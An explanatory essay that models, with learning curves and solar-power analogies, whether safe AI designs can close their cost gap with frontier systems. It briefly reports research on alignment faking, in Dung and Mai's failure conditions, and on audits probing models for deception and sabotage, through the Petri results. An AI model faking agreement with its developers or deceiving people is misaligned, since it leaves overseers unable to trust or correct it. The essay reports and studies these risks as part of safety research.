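# Safe AI designs and the moving capability frontier: can falling costs close the gap?

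## What is being compared: safe AI designs, the frontier and the gap between them

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially as they become more capable. Most of this research looks for ways to improve the behaviour of systems that AI companies already build. A smaller body of work proposes building a different kind of system, designed to prevent certain dangerous behaviours from arising. One such proposal is for a system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals of its own.

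Safe AI designs tend to cost more or do less than the systems they would replace. Some people hope that investment and use will make them cheaper and more competitive, as happened with solar power. One formal version of this hope is Wright's law, the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. But the leading AI systems are improving quickly too. Whether falling costs could close the gap depends on which systems are compared and which units are used to measure the gap.

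### Safeguards and safe designs

To build today's leading language models, companies first train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further on examples of good answers. They usually then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training shifts the model towards highly rated ones. Most of the alignment techniques reviewed in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) are compatible with this way of building models. They adjust the training or intervene on the network's internal activity afterwards, and a company can adopt many of them without changing what it builds. Like the filters and monitors that companies put around a finished model, these techniques are safeguards added to a standard system.

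A safe design is an AI system built in a way that should itself rule out or reduce dangerous behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is working on one such design, called Scientist AI. It is a predictor that estimates the probability of events. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world. The formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) covers only the predictor, which someone could still build into a system that acts.

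*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes another family of designs, in which a verifier checks the AI system against a safety specification and a model of the world, then issues a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded this kind of work under the name Safeguarded AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that, with current methods, such techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. A third approach is to build a model whose workings people can read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained at OpenAI with nearly all their connections set to zero, so that a researcher can trace the few that produce a given answer.

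People want safe designs even though some safeguards are already easy to adopt, because they worry that those safeguards may all fail together. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a model learning early in training to fake agreement with its developers' goals. RLHF and the other techniques that are easy to adopt shared almost all of these weaknesses, largely because they rely on the same training recipe. Scientist AI avoided four of the seven entirely. Its one clear weakness was capability, since Dung and Mai expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than standard ones for the foreseeable future. Their analysis is theoretical and they call it exploratory, so it is stronger as an explanation of why people want safe designs than as evidence that the designs would work.

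### The alignment tax

The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date. As it advances, a design can fall behind without getting any worse. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of a proposal to build nothing beyond the 2010 level. AI systems at that level cannot cause a catastrophe, but the plan is unworkable because more capable systems are so beneficial that many developers would build them anyway. In 2010, adopting the same rule would not have required giving up any existing capability.

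Such a cost is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines it as what a developer gives up to make an AI system aligned, beyond what an unaligned one would require. This can be money, developer time, computing power or performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning the system would take away all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the spread of the term to Paul Christiano, both alignment researchers.

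The tax matters because developers and buyers have alternatives. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use models through an API can easily switch suppliers. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and reduces general capability only slightly.

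Some safeguards pass this test easily. Leike reports that in OpenAI's human evaluations, people preferred a version of InstructGPT (a language model trained with human feedback) to the plain GPT-3 model, which was more than a hundred times larger. The tax was negative for most uses, and commercial interest alone was enough to get the technique adopted.

Developers could also reduce a high safety tax by limiting it to dangerous actions. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) objects that the competitive argument usually assumes the tax applies to every action. If a system needed a hundred times the computation on only 0.1% of its actions, its total computation would rise by about 10% rather than a hundredfold. However, Leike thought a 10% tax might already lose customers, and someone would have to identify the dangerous actions in advance.

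### A small surcharge and a gap between designs

People use the term alignment tax for costs of very different size. Research on safety training usually means something narrow by it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the same model afterwards. The formula compares a model with its own earlier state. For a design that nobody derived from a standard model there is no earlier state, and the only available comparison is with a rival system.

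By one estimate, safety regulation also adds little to the cost of training a frontier model. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require large developers to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He put the testing at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6, then a future model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the true figure nearer 1%, and he allowed perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands. The estimate is rough and relies partly on unnamed insiders, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion that the cost is small. All of this money goes on procedures and leaves the system's design unchanged.

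Gao and colleagues report that their readable models, which use a different design, need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of comparable capability. They write that better software and optimisation could reduce this ratio, but they think networks of this type are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. Their models were tiny and trained only on Python code, so the ratio for a large general model is unknown. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the method as substantially more expensive than standard training and hard to extend beyond tens of millions of active connections.

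The gap between designs can be narrower than this. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They inserted a layer that expresses each prediction partly in terms of about 33,000 labelled concepts. This layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model, about 4% in Steerling-8B and, they project, under 1% at frontier size. They describe the penalty for interpretability as a small offset that stays fixed as models grow. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average test performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times more computation.

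The company made these measurements itself, and the comparison is with small open models that are far from the frontier. Madsen and colleagues also concede that the concept layer burdens their smallest models disproportionately, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The transparency is also of a weaker kind, because the layer shows which concepts contributed to an output, but the computation that selected those concepts still happens inside an ordinary network. No single overhead figure describes "interpretable AI", since one version adds a few per cent and another several hundredfold.

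### Problems solved once and problems that return

Any such figure describes one moment, and the tax may change as systems become more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) considers two common ways of describing AI safety that seem hard to reconcile, as finding a solution, after which investment can stop, and as paying a tax forever. It treats both as special cases of one function, which gives the level of safety $S$ needed to avert the danger at each level of capability $C$ that a dangerous technology reaches. The question is how $S$ changes as $C$ rises.

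The curve flattens for problems that people solve once. Builders who learned to use fire-resistant materials, for example, could apply them to much larger buildings than they had first imagined. For an ongoing problem the curve keeps climbing, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology opens new routes of attack. Cotton-Barratt points out that most real cases are mixtures. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every message slightly less efficient to send.

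Measured in money, the tax is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. Cotton-Barratt expects this ratio to peak somewhere in the middle of a technology's development, because weak systems need little protection and mature ones can reuse finished research. He thinks the height of the peak matters most. A society should manage fairly easily if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but it would need very serious coordination if safety required a thousand times the capability budget.

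Cotton-Barratt's model describes a single technology and what it takes to keep it safe, without a competitor. When two designs compete, it also matters whether the extra engineering in the safe one carries over as the design grows. If a predictor's absence of goals, once achieved, holds at every size, the extra engineering becomes a smaller share of the total cost. But if each new level of capability needs its own proof or concept library, the safe design's developers have to repeat that work every time the frontier moves.

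### Three measures of the gap

An AI system can lose to a rival by being worse, by being dearer or by arriving late. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated these as performance-, cost- and date-competitiveness, and a measure of the gap corresponds to each:

- The cost ratio is what the safe design costs at a given capability, divided by what the frontier design costs at the same capability.
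- The time lag is how long after the frontier the safe design reaches the same capability.
- The performance gap is the difference in capability between the two designs at the same date and the same spending.

It is tempting to treat these as one quantity in different units, but the exchange rate between them changes. Suppose that a certain piece of work costs $100 with the frontier design and $1,000 with the safe design, a cost ratio of ten, and that both designs get cheaper at the same pace. If the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, the safe design will do the work for $100 in a year's time, so it is one year behind. If the cost falls a hundredfold a year, it drops tenfold in the first six months, and the safe design is only six months behind. In general, with a cost ratio $r$ and costs that fall by a factor $f$ each year, the lag in years is

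$$L = \frac{\log r}{\log f}.$$

The performance gap depends on how much capability extra money buys at a given date. For example, each tenfold increase in spending might add 10 points on some test.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability | Cost ratio | Time lag | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 | 12 months | 10 points |
| Hundredfold | 10 | 6 months | 10 points |
| Hundredfold | 100 | 12 months | 20 points |

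The safe design's lag in time is half as long in the second row as in the first, although the design is no more competitive on cost or performance. In the third row, the lag is the same as in the first, but the design is far less competitive on both.

These yearly rates are invented for the arithmetic. For real systems, Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models. At that rate, his 2% surcharge for safety rules would delay a developer by three to six days. A hundredfold to thousandfold cost ratio, like the one Gao and colleagues report, would mean a delay of two to six years. The conversion is crude, since Alexander had national stocks of chips in mind and the readable models are so small, but the difference between days and years is large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off.

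Whether speed, performance or cost decides the outcome depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a case in which one AI system reaches some threshold and then improves so fast that its owner gains control over everyone else. In that case, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead spreads through the economy over several decades, he expects a 100-day delay to be mostly irrelevant and the designs with the best combination of performance and cost to win.

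## The case that safe designs will become cheap, as solar power did

Hardly anyone has yet built or used a safe AI design, so its present cost may be a poor guide to its cost after years of investment. Solar panels, the usual precedent, cost about $100 per watt of capacity in the 1970s and cost less than $0.30 today. In 2025, alignment researchers who wanted more public money for their field argued that alignment could follow the same path, with early investment reducing its overhead. They pointed out that people had for decades dismissed clean power as an expensive luxury. Research funding, government support and growing scale then made it cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions, and buyers began to choose it for its price. The conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, for example, decided in 2015 to switch to renewable electricity because wind and solar offered lower and more stable long-term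 costs.

They also pointed to RLHF, which researchers developed to make models less harmful. The leading companies now use it, or a close variant, because their products would be worse without it. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, the safety researcher Gleave (2025) wanted the whole field to meet this standard, with safety techniques good enough that everyone would choose to use them, because capable developers now work in several countries and no widespread international regulation binds them.

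Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition is already having this effect. His article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, relies mainly on results from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A second model then scores the outcome. Over 2025 the misalignment scores fell sharply while the models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress and treats xAI as an exception. He warns that the trend may not continue through the next large jump in capability.

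Gleave and Rinehart mostly discuss safeguards rather than safe designs. RLHF also did not have to become cheaper before companies adopted it, since its tax was already negative for most uses. Its spread is good evidence that companies will adopt a profitable safety method, but much weaker evidence that a design costing a hundred times as much as its rival will ever become profitable. The hope that safe designs will become cheap therefore depends on the comparison with solar, and specifically on how investment and use make a technology cheaper.

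### How prices fall with production

In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright published a study of aeroplane manufacture. He had found that the cost of labour and materials fell in a regular way as a factory built more aeroplanes. The Boston Consulting Group extended the idea in the 1960s from individual inputs to the total cost of a product. The IEA's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000), a handbook from the International Energy Agency, writes the relationship as

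$$P = P_0 X^{-E},$$

where $P$ is the price, $X$ is the total quantity produced so far, $P_0$ is the price when that total was one unit, and $E$ sets how steeply the price falls. Each time $X$ doubles, the price falls by the same fraction, $1 - 2^{-E}$, which is called the learning rate.

With a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling of cumulative production and $64 after two. Ten doublings, which multiply cumulative production by about a thousand, bring the price down to about $11. Solar panels had a learning rate of 18% between 1976 and 1992. On the fitted curve, the price was $32 a watt when manufacturers had sold one megawatt in total, and $5.90 by 1992, when they had sold 340 megawatts.

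A new technology gains most from this pattern because its early doublings require little production. The solar industry could get its first 18% reduction by going from one megawatt to two, but at 100 megawatts it had to sell another 100 to get the same reduction again. Conventional coal plants might need another 1,000 gigawatts for their next doubling, so their builders would hardly notice any learning in a stable market. The most encouraging part of the case for safe designs is that they have so little production behind them that a modest programme could take them through several doublings.

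The learning rate is hard to know in advance. The IEA reports an average of 18% across 108 cases in manufacturing firms, but costs fell by about 45% with each doubling of cumulative output in the best case and rose by 7 or 8% in the worst. The IEA also acknowledges that no theory explains the curve's shape or what determines the rate.

Wright's law also depends on a stable unit of production. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, note that a cost trend may hold only while the product's performance criteria stay the same. The Model T followed Wright's law well while Ford made it, but Ford's later cars performed better and cost more. A watt of solar capacity is the same product from one decade to the next. The nearest equivalent for AI is a piece of work at a fixed level of capability, which is also the basis of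 the cost ratio.

### The money spent before the prices meet

A technology that is too expensive to sell never gets the production that would make it cheap. The IEA calls this lock-out, and it is the main economic argument for supporting a challenger early. Somebody has to pay the difference between the challenger's price and the incumbent's until the two meet. The total of these extra payments is the learning investment:

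$$\text{learning investment} = \int_{X_0}^{X_b} \left(P_0 X^{-E} - P_b\right) dX,$$

where $P_b$ is the incumbent's price, $X_0$ is the challenger's cumulative production today and $X_b$ is its cumulative production when it reaches that price.

In the late 1990s, the IEA estimated that solar panels would have to fall to $0.50 a watt to compete with large fossil-fuel power stations. At a learning rate of 20%, this would take about 200 gigawatts of cumulative production and a further $60 billion in learning investments, on top of the $3–4 billion already made. The available data also allowed a rate of 22%, which would lower the further investment to $40 billion, or 18%, which would raise it to $120 billion.

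The sensitivity is greater over a wider range. Suppose a challenger costs ten times as much as an incumbent whose price stays constant, and the challenger's total production so far would cost $1 million at today's price.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative production | Learning investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5 | 88-fold | $7 million |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,300-fold | $59 million |
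| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8-million-fold | $68 billion |

Safe AI designs are too new to have an established learning rate, so nobody can say which row would apply to them. The readable models built at OpenAI start from a worse position because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones. At a learning rate of 20%, they would need 21 to 31 doublings to close that gap, even if ordinary models stopped improving.

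Governments need to pay only part of the learning investment. In the 1990s, Japan began to subsidise solar panels on private roofs, covering half of the gap between the actual price and a target of $3 a watt. The price of a complete system fell from over $30 a watt to about $8 by 1998. The IEA calculated that $1.5 billion in subsidies would draw in another $7.2 billion from households and electricity companies by 2007. Homeowners would then buy panels without help, although solar would still be too expensive to compete with large power stations. The plan also relied on buyers elsewhere to contribute about $10 billion.

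Solar went on to beat the IEA's target. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that panel prices have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. By 2023, panels cost about $0.26 a watt, roughly half the IEA's target even before allowing for inflation. The longer fall from $100 to under $0.30 a watt averaged about 11% a year over half a century. Other installation costs, including wiring, labour and permits, have fallen at much the same pace. If these trends continue, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. They expect $12–15 if costs follow production and the growth in deployment slows.

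Wind power also had decades of support and growth, but its costs fell less than solar's. Turbine prices have fallen by only about 4% a year since 1980, and the other costs of building a wind farm have shown no lasting decline in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. They say this is because manufacturers made turbines cheaper per unit of power by making them bigger, which also made them harder to install. Solar panels stayed much the same size, so installers could standardise the work.

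Safe AI designs could resemble either technology, depending on how much of the extra engineering developers can reuse from one model to the next.

### Whether policy or general progress made solar cheap

Some AI safety researchers doubt that solar is a precedent. In an online debate about steering the field towards safer kinds of AI, one sceptic asked for an example of humanity deliberately developing a safer but initially less competitive technology, based on different principles, and then replacing the dangerous one with it. Plastic billiard balls helped to save elephants, but he thought they had succeeded because they were cheaper than ivory. He accepted solar as the best candidate, but said it had not yet solved the problem because it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy. He also said nobody had shown that subsidies had made it cheap, rather than general technical progress and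 ordinary market incentives.

Another participant replied that renewables had grown to about 40% of the European Union's supply. The sceptic answered that the figure was for electricity, which is only part of energy use. In either case, renewables' share of supply does not explain why their price fell. Others objected that governments accept higher costs for safety all the time, and that chemists who began with unstable explosives later found ones that were both stable and effective. These are reasonable examples of people choosing safety, but most involve rules or a wider choice of products, so they do not show that subsidies can make an expensive alternative cheap.

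Harmon (2000), in *Experience Curves of Photovoltaic Technology*, traced solar costs back to the late 1960s and credited their fall to joint investment by manufacturers and governments. But a second model fits the same history. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a steady percentage each year regardless of how much anyone produces. McNerney and colleagues explain that this is compatible with Wright's law whenever production grows exponentially, as solar production has. The choice of model matters for policy because, if Wright's law describes the cause, a subsidy that brings forward production also brings forward the fall in price, whereas if time alone is responsible, the subsidy pays for panels that would have become cheaper on the same schedule anyway.

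The two explanations are easier to separate when production rises for reasons other than falling prices. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, when military need created the demand. The study indicates that stimulating demand lowers prices, although a simple trend over time predicted prices about as well. This supports the idea that deliberate policy helped lower solar prices, but it doesn't show how much they would have fallen anyway.

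Baumgärtner and Farmer also dispute the common belief that China made solar cheap, attributing only about 0.05% of the total price decline to it. Solar electricity had already become about a thousand times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese manufacturers entered the world market in force. The 0.05% figure is so small because it is measured against the very high price of 1957. China matters more in proportional terms, which are what a learning curve tracks, though most of the progress still came earlier. Chinese panels cost about a sixth as much as those in protected markets such as Japan, and a sixfold reduction is roughly a fifth of the way to a ten-thousandfold one.

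The researcher whose proposal had started the debate replied that, for AI, nobody needs to settle this history. Developers know roughly what an experiment of a given size costs, so the problem is raising the money, and a strong enough safety case might persuade funders to provide it. He also thought a safe design would be useful before it won any market, because AI companies with an alternative ready would find it easier to take signs of danger in their existing systems seriously.

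His second point holds even if the alternative is somewhat worse than the system it replaces. His first is less convincing. Knowing the price of one experiment is like knowing the price of one solar panel. The IEA knew that in the 1990s, but not how many panels people would have to buy before the price fell far enough, and the same uncertainty applies to experiments.

There is also a limit to how much extra money can shorten the process. An industry needs time to expand its factories and train its workers, and it learns less from each installation if it builds many at once without a chance to study the results. Critics of the clean-energy comparison similarly worried that developers might build dangerously capable AI systems with current methods before the investment produced results. A supporter of the comparison could only reply that he hoped there would be enough time.

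### The price that solar had to meet

A learning investment is finite only if the challenger can eventually match the incumbent's price. In its solar calculation, the IEA assumed that the incumbent's price would stay constant throughout the learning period, and called this a good first approximation. The history of coal power in the United States shows why the assumption was reasonable.

McNerney and colleagues reconstructed the cost of American coal-fired electricity from 1882 to 2006 and separated it into fuel, construction and operation. Coal power also improved quickly for much of that time, and the cost of a kilowatt-hour fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. More than half of the fall came from plants turning a larger share of the coal's energy into electricity. That share rose from less than 3% in the earliest plants to an average of 32–34% by about 1960. Another quarter of the fall came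 from running plants closer to full capacity.

Average efficiency then stayed about the same for the next 50 years, because further gains required higher temperatures and pressures that were not worth the expense. Construction costs had been falling since the start of the century, but they doubled between 1970 and 1987 and then levelled off. New pollution rules caused part of the increase, with equipment to remove sulphur adding about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%, but much of it remains unexplained. By 2006, coal-fired electricity cost 57% more than in 1970.

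The price of coal fluctuated for more than a century with no long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues conclude that this price sets a minimum for the cost of coal power, since cheaper plants would still have to buy fuel. Raising average efficiency from 33% to 43% would have cut fuel costs by only 23%, and repeating the earlier tenfold efficiency gain is physically impossible.

Natural gas was a less predictable competitor, especially after the shale boom made it cheaper in the United States. But American coal power did not get cheaper during the decades when solar made much of its progress, so each drop in panel prices narrowed the gap between solar and coal.

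## The objection that the frontier improves as well

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, made the comparison with solar power in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025). It cited the fall in panel prices, which shows only how much cheaper solar became than it had been. To catch up with coal power, solar also needed coal's costs to stay flat, and they nearly did.

The frontier keeps improving, so a safe AI design narrows the gap only if its costs fall faster than the frontier's. If both fall at the same rate, the safe design can become thousands of times cheaper and stay just as far behind. Someone who raises this objection can accept that investment and use will make safe designs cheap, and deny only that this will make them competitive. Critics of AE Studio's comparison mostly asked whether there would be enough time, but no amount of time is enough if the two rates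 are equal.

### The time to parity

Suppose that the cost of a fixed piece of work falls at a steady rate $s$ with the safe design and $f$ with the frontier design. After $t$ years the two costs are

$$C_s(t) = C_s(0)\,e^{-st}, \qquad C_f(t) = C_f(0)\,e^{-ft},$$

and dividing one by the other gives the cost ratio,

$$R(t) = R_0\,e^{-(s-f)t},$$

where $R_0$ is the ratio today. The costs are equal when $R(t) = 1$, which happens after

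$$T = \frac{\ln R_0}{s - f}$$

years. Only the difference between the rates appears in the formula. If $s$ equals $f$, the ratio never changes, and if $s$ is smaller, the ratio grows. The letter $f$ stood earlier for the factor by which costs fall in a year. Here it is the natural logarithm of that factor, so a tenfold yearly fall is a rate of 2.3. For slow rates the difference hardly matters, since a rate of 10% means a fall of about 9.5% a year.

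Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the cost histories of 53 technologies and used solar panels to show how one technology might overtake another. Panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. They imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost, like coal's, showed no trend. Since $\ln 3$ is about 1.10, solar at that rate would need $1.10 / 0.10$, or about 11 years, to match the rival's cost.

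If solar's cost falls at the same rate as before but the rival's cost also falls, by 5% a year, the same calculation gives 22 years. If the rival's cost falls by 10% a year, solar never catches up.

The technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data improved at very different rates. Concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to focus sunlight, became about 7% cheaper each year. If solar panels started at three times the cost of a rival improving at that pace, they would take 37 years to catch up. The cost of transistors fell at a rate of about 50% a year. If the rival improved that fast, solar panels would still lose two-thirds of their price in 11 years, but they would then cost 244 times as much as the rival.

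A rival technology that improves once delays parity by a fixed time, but one that keeps improving can prevent parity altogether. Farmer and Lafond considered a one-time doubling of the efficiency of coal plants, which they called a spectacular improvement, and calculated that solar panels make the same twofold progress in about 7.5 years.

### The chance of overtaking by luck

Real costs do not fall smoothly. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the logarithm of a technology's cost moves each year by its average trend plus a random surprise, and the surprises accumulate. A run of good years for the challenger, or bad ones for the incumbent, can therefore bring the costs together early. The probability that the challenger is cheaper after $\tau$ years is

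$$\Pr = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_Z}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_Z}\right)\right], \qquad \mu_Z = (s-f)\tau - \ln R_0 .$$

Here $\mu_Z$ is the challenger's expected lead, measured in logarithms, and $\sigma_Z$ is the typical error in that forecast. The function erf converts the ratio of the two into a probability. At the parity time $T$, the expected lead is zero, so the probability is exactly one half whatever the amount of noise.

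The error grows with the length of the forecast:

$$\sigma_Z^2 = \frac{K_s^2 + K_f^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right) - 2\theta\right].$$

$K_s$ and $K_f$ measure how much the two costs fluctuate from year to year, and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trends. The term $\tau$ accounts for future surprises. The term $\tau^2/m$ accounts for possible error in the estimated trends, which matters more the further ahead one projects. The parameter $\theta$ describes how much one year's surprise carries over into the next.

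Farmer and Lafond tested the model by placing themselves at past dates and forecasting costs that they already knew. Across more than 6,000 such forecasts, a $\theta$ of 0.63 matched the size of the errors well, though over long periods technologies improved slightly less than predicted. For solar, $K$ was 0.15 and $m$ was 33. If the rival is equally volatile, the formula gives these results:

| Rival's yearly fall in cost | Expected time to parity | Chance that solar is cheaper after 11 years | Chance that solar is cheaper after 22 years |
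|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 years | 50% | 74% |
| 5% | 22 years | 31% | 50% |
| 10% | Never | 16% | 26% |

So "never" describes the expected path, and a challenger that improves no faster than its rival might still win by chance. But chance can also work against the challenger. In the bottom row, solar also has a 26% chance of costing more than nine times as much as its rival after 22 years.

Luck probably matters less to a safe AI design's chances of catching up than the table suggests. The formula assumes that surprises in the two technologies are independent, but safe and frontier designs run on much the same chips, so an unexpectedly good year for chips makes both cheaper and leaves their cost ratio unchanged. Forecasts about AI are also likely to be less accurate than forecasts about solar, because Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest also improved most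 erratically.

### A tenfold gap when costs fall tenfold a year

Suppose again that a job costs $100 with the frontier design and $1,000 with the safe design, and that both costs fall tenfold a year. After three years the safe design does the job for $1. It has become a thousand times cheaper, a fall that took solar panels about five decades from the late 1950s. But the frontier design now does the job for 10 cents, so the safe design is still ten times as expensive and one year behind.

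If the safe design's cost fell fifteenfold a year instead, its rate advantage would be $\ln 15 - \ln 10$, or about 0.41, and it would reach parity in $2.30/0.41$, or about 5.7 years. By then the frontier design would be nearly 500,000 times cheaper than today and the safe design nearly 5 million times cheaper. The safe design's developers would have to sustain that rate advantage throughout.

The next table gives the years to parity for other cases, with the frontier's cost always falling tenfold a year.

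| Safe design's yearly fall in cost | Starting ratio of 10 | Starting ratio of 100 | Starting ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Never | Never | Never |
| Elevenfold | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Fifteenfold | 5.7 | 11 | 17 |
| Twentyfold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |

Gao and colleagues reported ratios between 100 and 1,000 for their readable models. The wait grows with the logarithm of the starting ratio, so widening the gap from 10 to 1,000 only triples the wait. A small change in the rate of improvement can matter more. A safe design that improves elevenfold a year instead of fifteenfold takes more than four times as long to catch up.

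Part of the improvement in AI comes from sources that any developer can use. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the fall in training costs to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, a factor of about 1.4 per year. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test about every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 per year.

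Suppose that a safe design could run on the same chips but could use none of the new algorithms. The cheaper chips would help both designs equally. The cost ratio would grow 2.5-fold a year unless the safe design's developers found improvements of their own. In general, if $h$ is the rate of improvement that both designs share, $u$ is the part that only the frontier can use and $v$ is the part that only the safe design can use, then $s = h + v$ and $f = h + u$, and the time to parity becomes

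$$T = \frac{\ln R_0}{v - u}.$$

Progress that helps safe designs and frontier systems equally does not change the gap between them. The falling cost of computing, a common reason for optimism, therefore does not help safe designs catch up. But their developers do not have to match all of the frontier's progress, only the part they cannot use themselves.

### The same race on learning curves

Wright's law makes costs depend on cumulative production instead of time. If two designs have the same learning rate $l$, and the safe design's cumulative production doubles $d_s$ times while the frontier's doubles $d_f$ times, the cost ratio becomes

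$$R = R_0\,(1-l)^{\,d_s - d_f}.$$

At a learning rate of 20%, a tenfold cost ratio disappears when $d_s - d_f$ reaches $\ln 10 / {-\ln 0.8}$, or about 10.3. A challenger therefore needs 10.3 doublings of cumulative production to catch an incumbent whose price is constant, but 10.3 more doublings than the incumbent makes if both are on the same kind of learning curve. If the frontier doubles its cumulative production five times in the meantime, the safe design must double its own 15.3 times, which means growing it about 41,000-fold instead of 1,300-fold.

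*Technological Learning in the Energy Sector*, by Junginger, van Sark and Faaij, gives a rule of thumb that costs fall by 10 to 30% with each doubling of production. If the safe design and the frontier share the same rate, closing a tenfold gap takes about 22 extra doublings at 10% and 6.5 at 30%, the same as against a fixed price. A safe design whose costs fell faster per doubling than the frontier's could catch up without growing faster. If its costs fell by 30% per doubling and the frontier's by 20%, a tenfold gap would close after both had doubled their production about 17 times.

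With equal learning rates, the safe design can catch up only if its total number of jobs doubles more often than the frontier design's. As with solar, its small base makes this easier at first. If customers have so far given the safe design a million jobs and the frontier design a billion, the safe design needs only another million to double its total. If its total doubles every three months while the frontier design's doubles once a year, it gains three doublings a year on the frontier design and catches up in about three and a half years.

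This advantage shrinks as the safe design grows. By the time it has made its 10.3 extra doublings, it will have done about 1.3 times as many jobs as the frontier design. Its last few doublings are therefore as hard to get as the frontier's own, and it cannot match the frontier's cost while remaining a niche product. It has to do still more jobs if it would cost more even with equal experience, perhaps because it performs extra checks. If it would cost twice as much, it needs about 8.6 times as much experience as the frontier design to reach equal cost.

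The two designs also compete for that experience, since a job that goes to the frontier design adds to the frontier's experience and not to the safe design's. The IEA treats the market in this way, as a place where technologies compete for opportunities to learn. A government could give the safe design work that it would not win on price, as Japan did for solar panels with its subsidies. But the amount of work needed depends on how much work the frontier design is getting at the same time, so a budget that would have been ample against a fixed price can be far too small against a moving frontier.

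### Why the largest investors reach new capabilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown wrote about developers with different budgets, but their argument also applies to designs with different costs. They observe that a given sum spent on training buys a more capable model every year, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that more and more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the same standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that everyone gets more for the same money, including the developers who were already ahead.

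Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual, all with fixed budgets, and a capability that appears once a model passes some level of performance. At the start, none can reach it. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer reaches it first, then the medium-sized one, and eventually the individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large developer has moved on to something better, so it keeps its lead even though all three now have the capability.

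If a safe design costs ten times as much as the frontier design for the same capability, a developer who spends $1 billion on it gets what a rival could get for $100 million. Cheaper training will steadily improve the safe design, but it will also improve what the rival can build with the full $1 billion. Progress may look excellent to the developer, because each year the safe design does things that no AI system could do a few years earlier. But it remains behind the current frontier because it still costs ten times as much.

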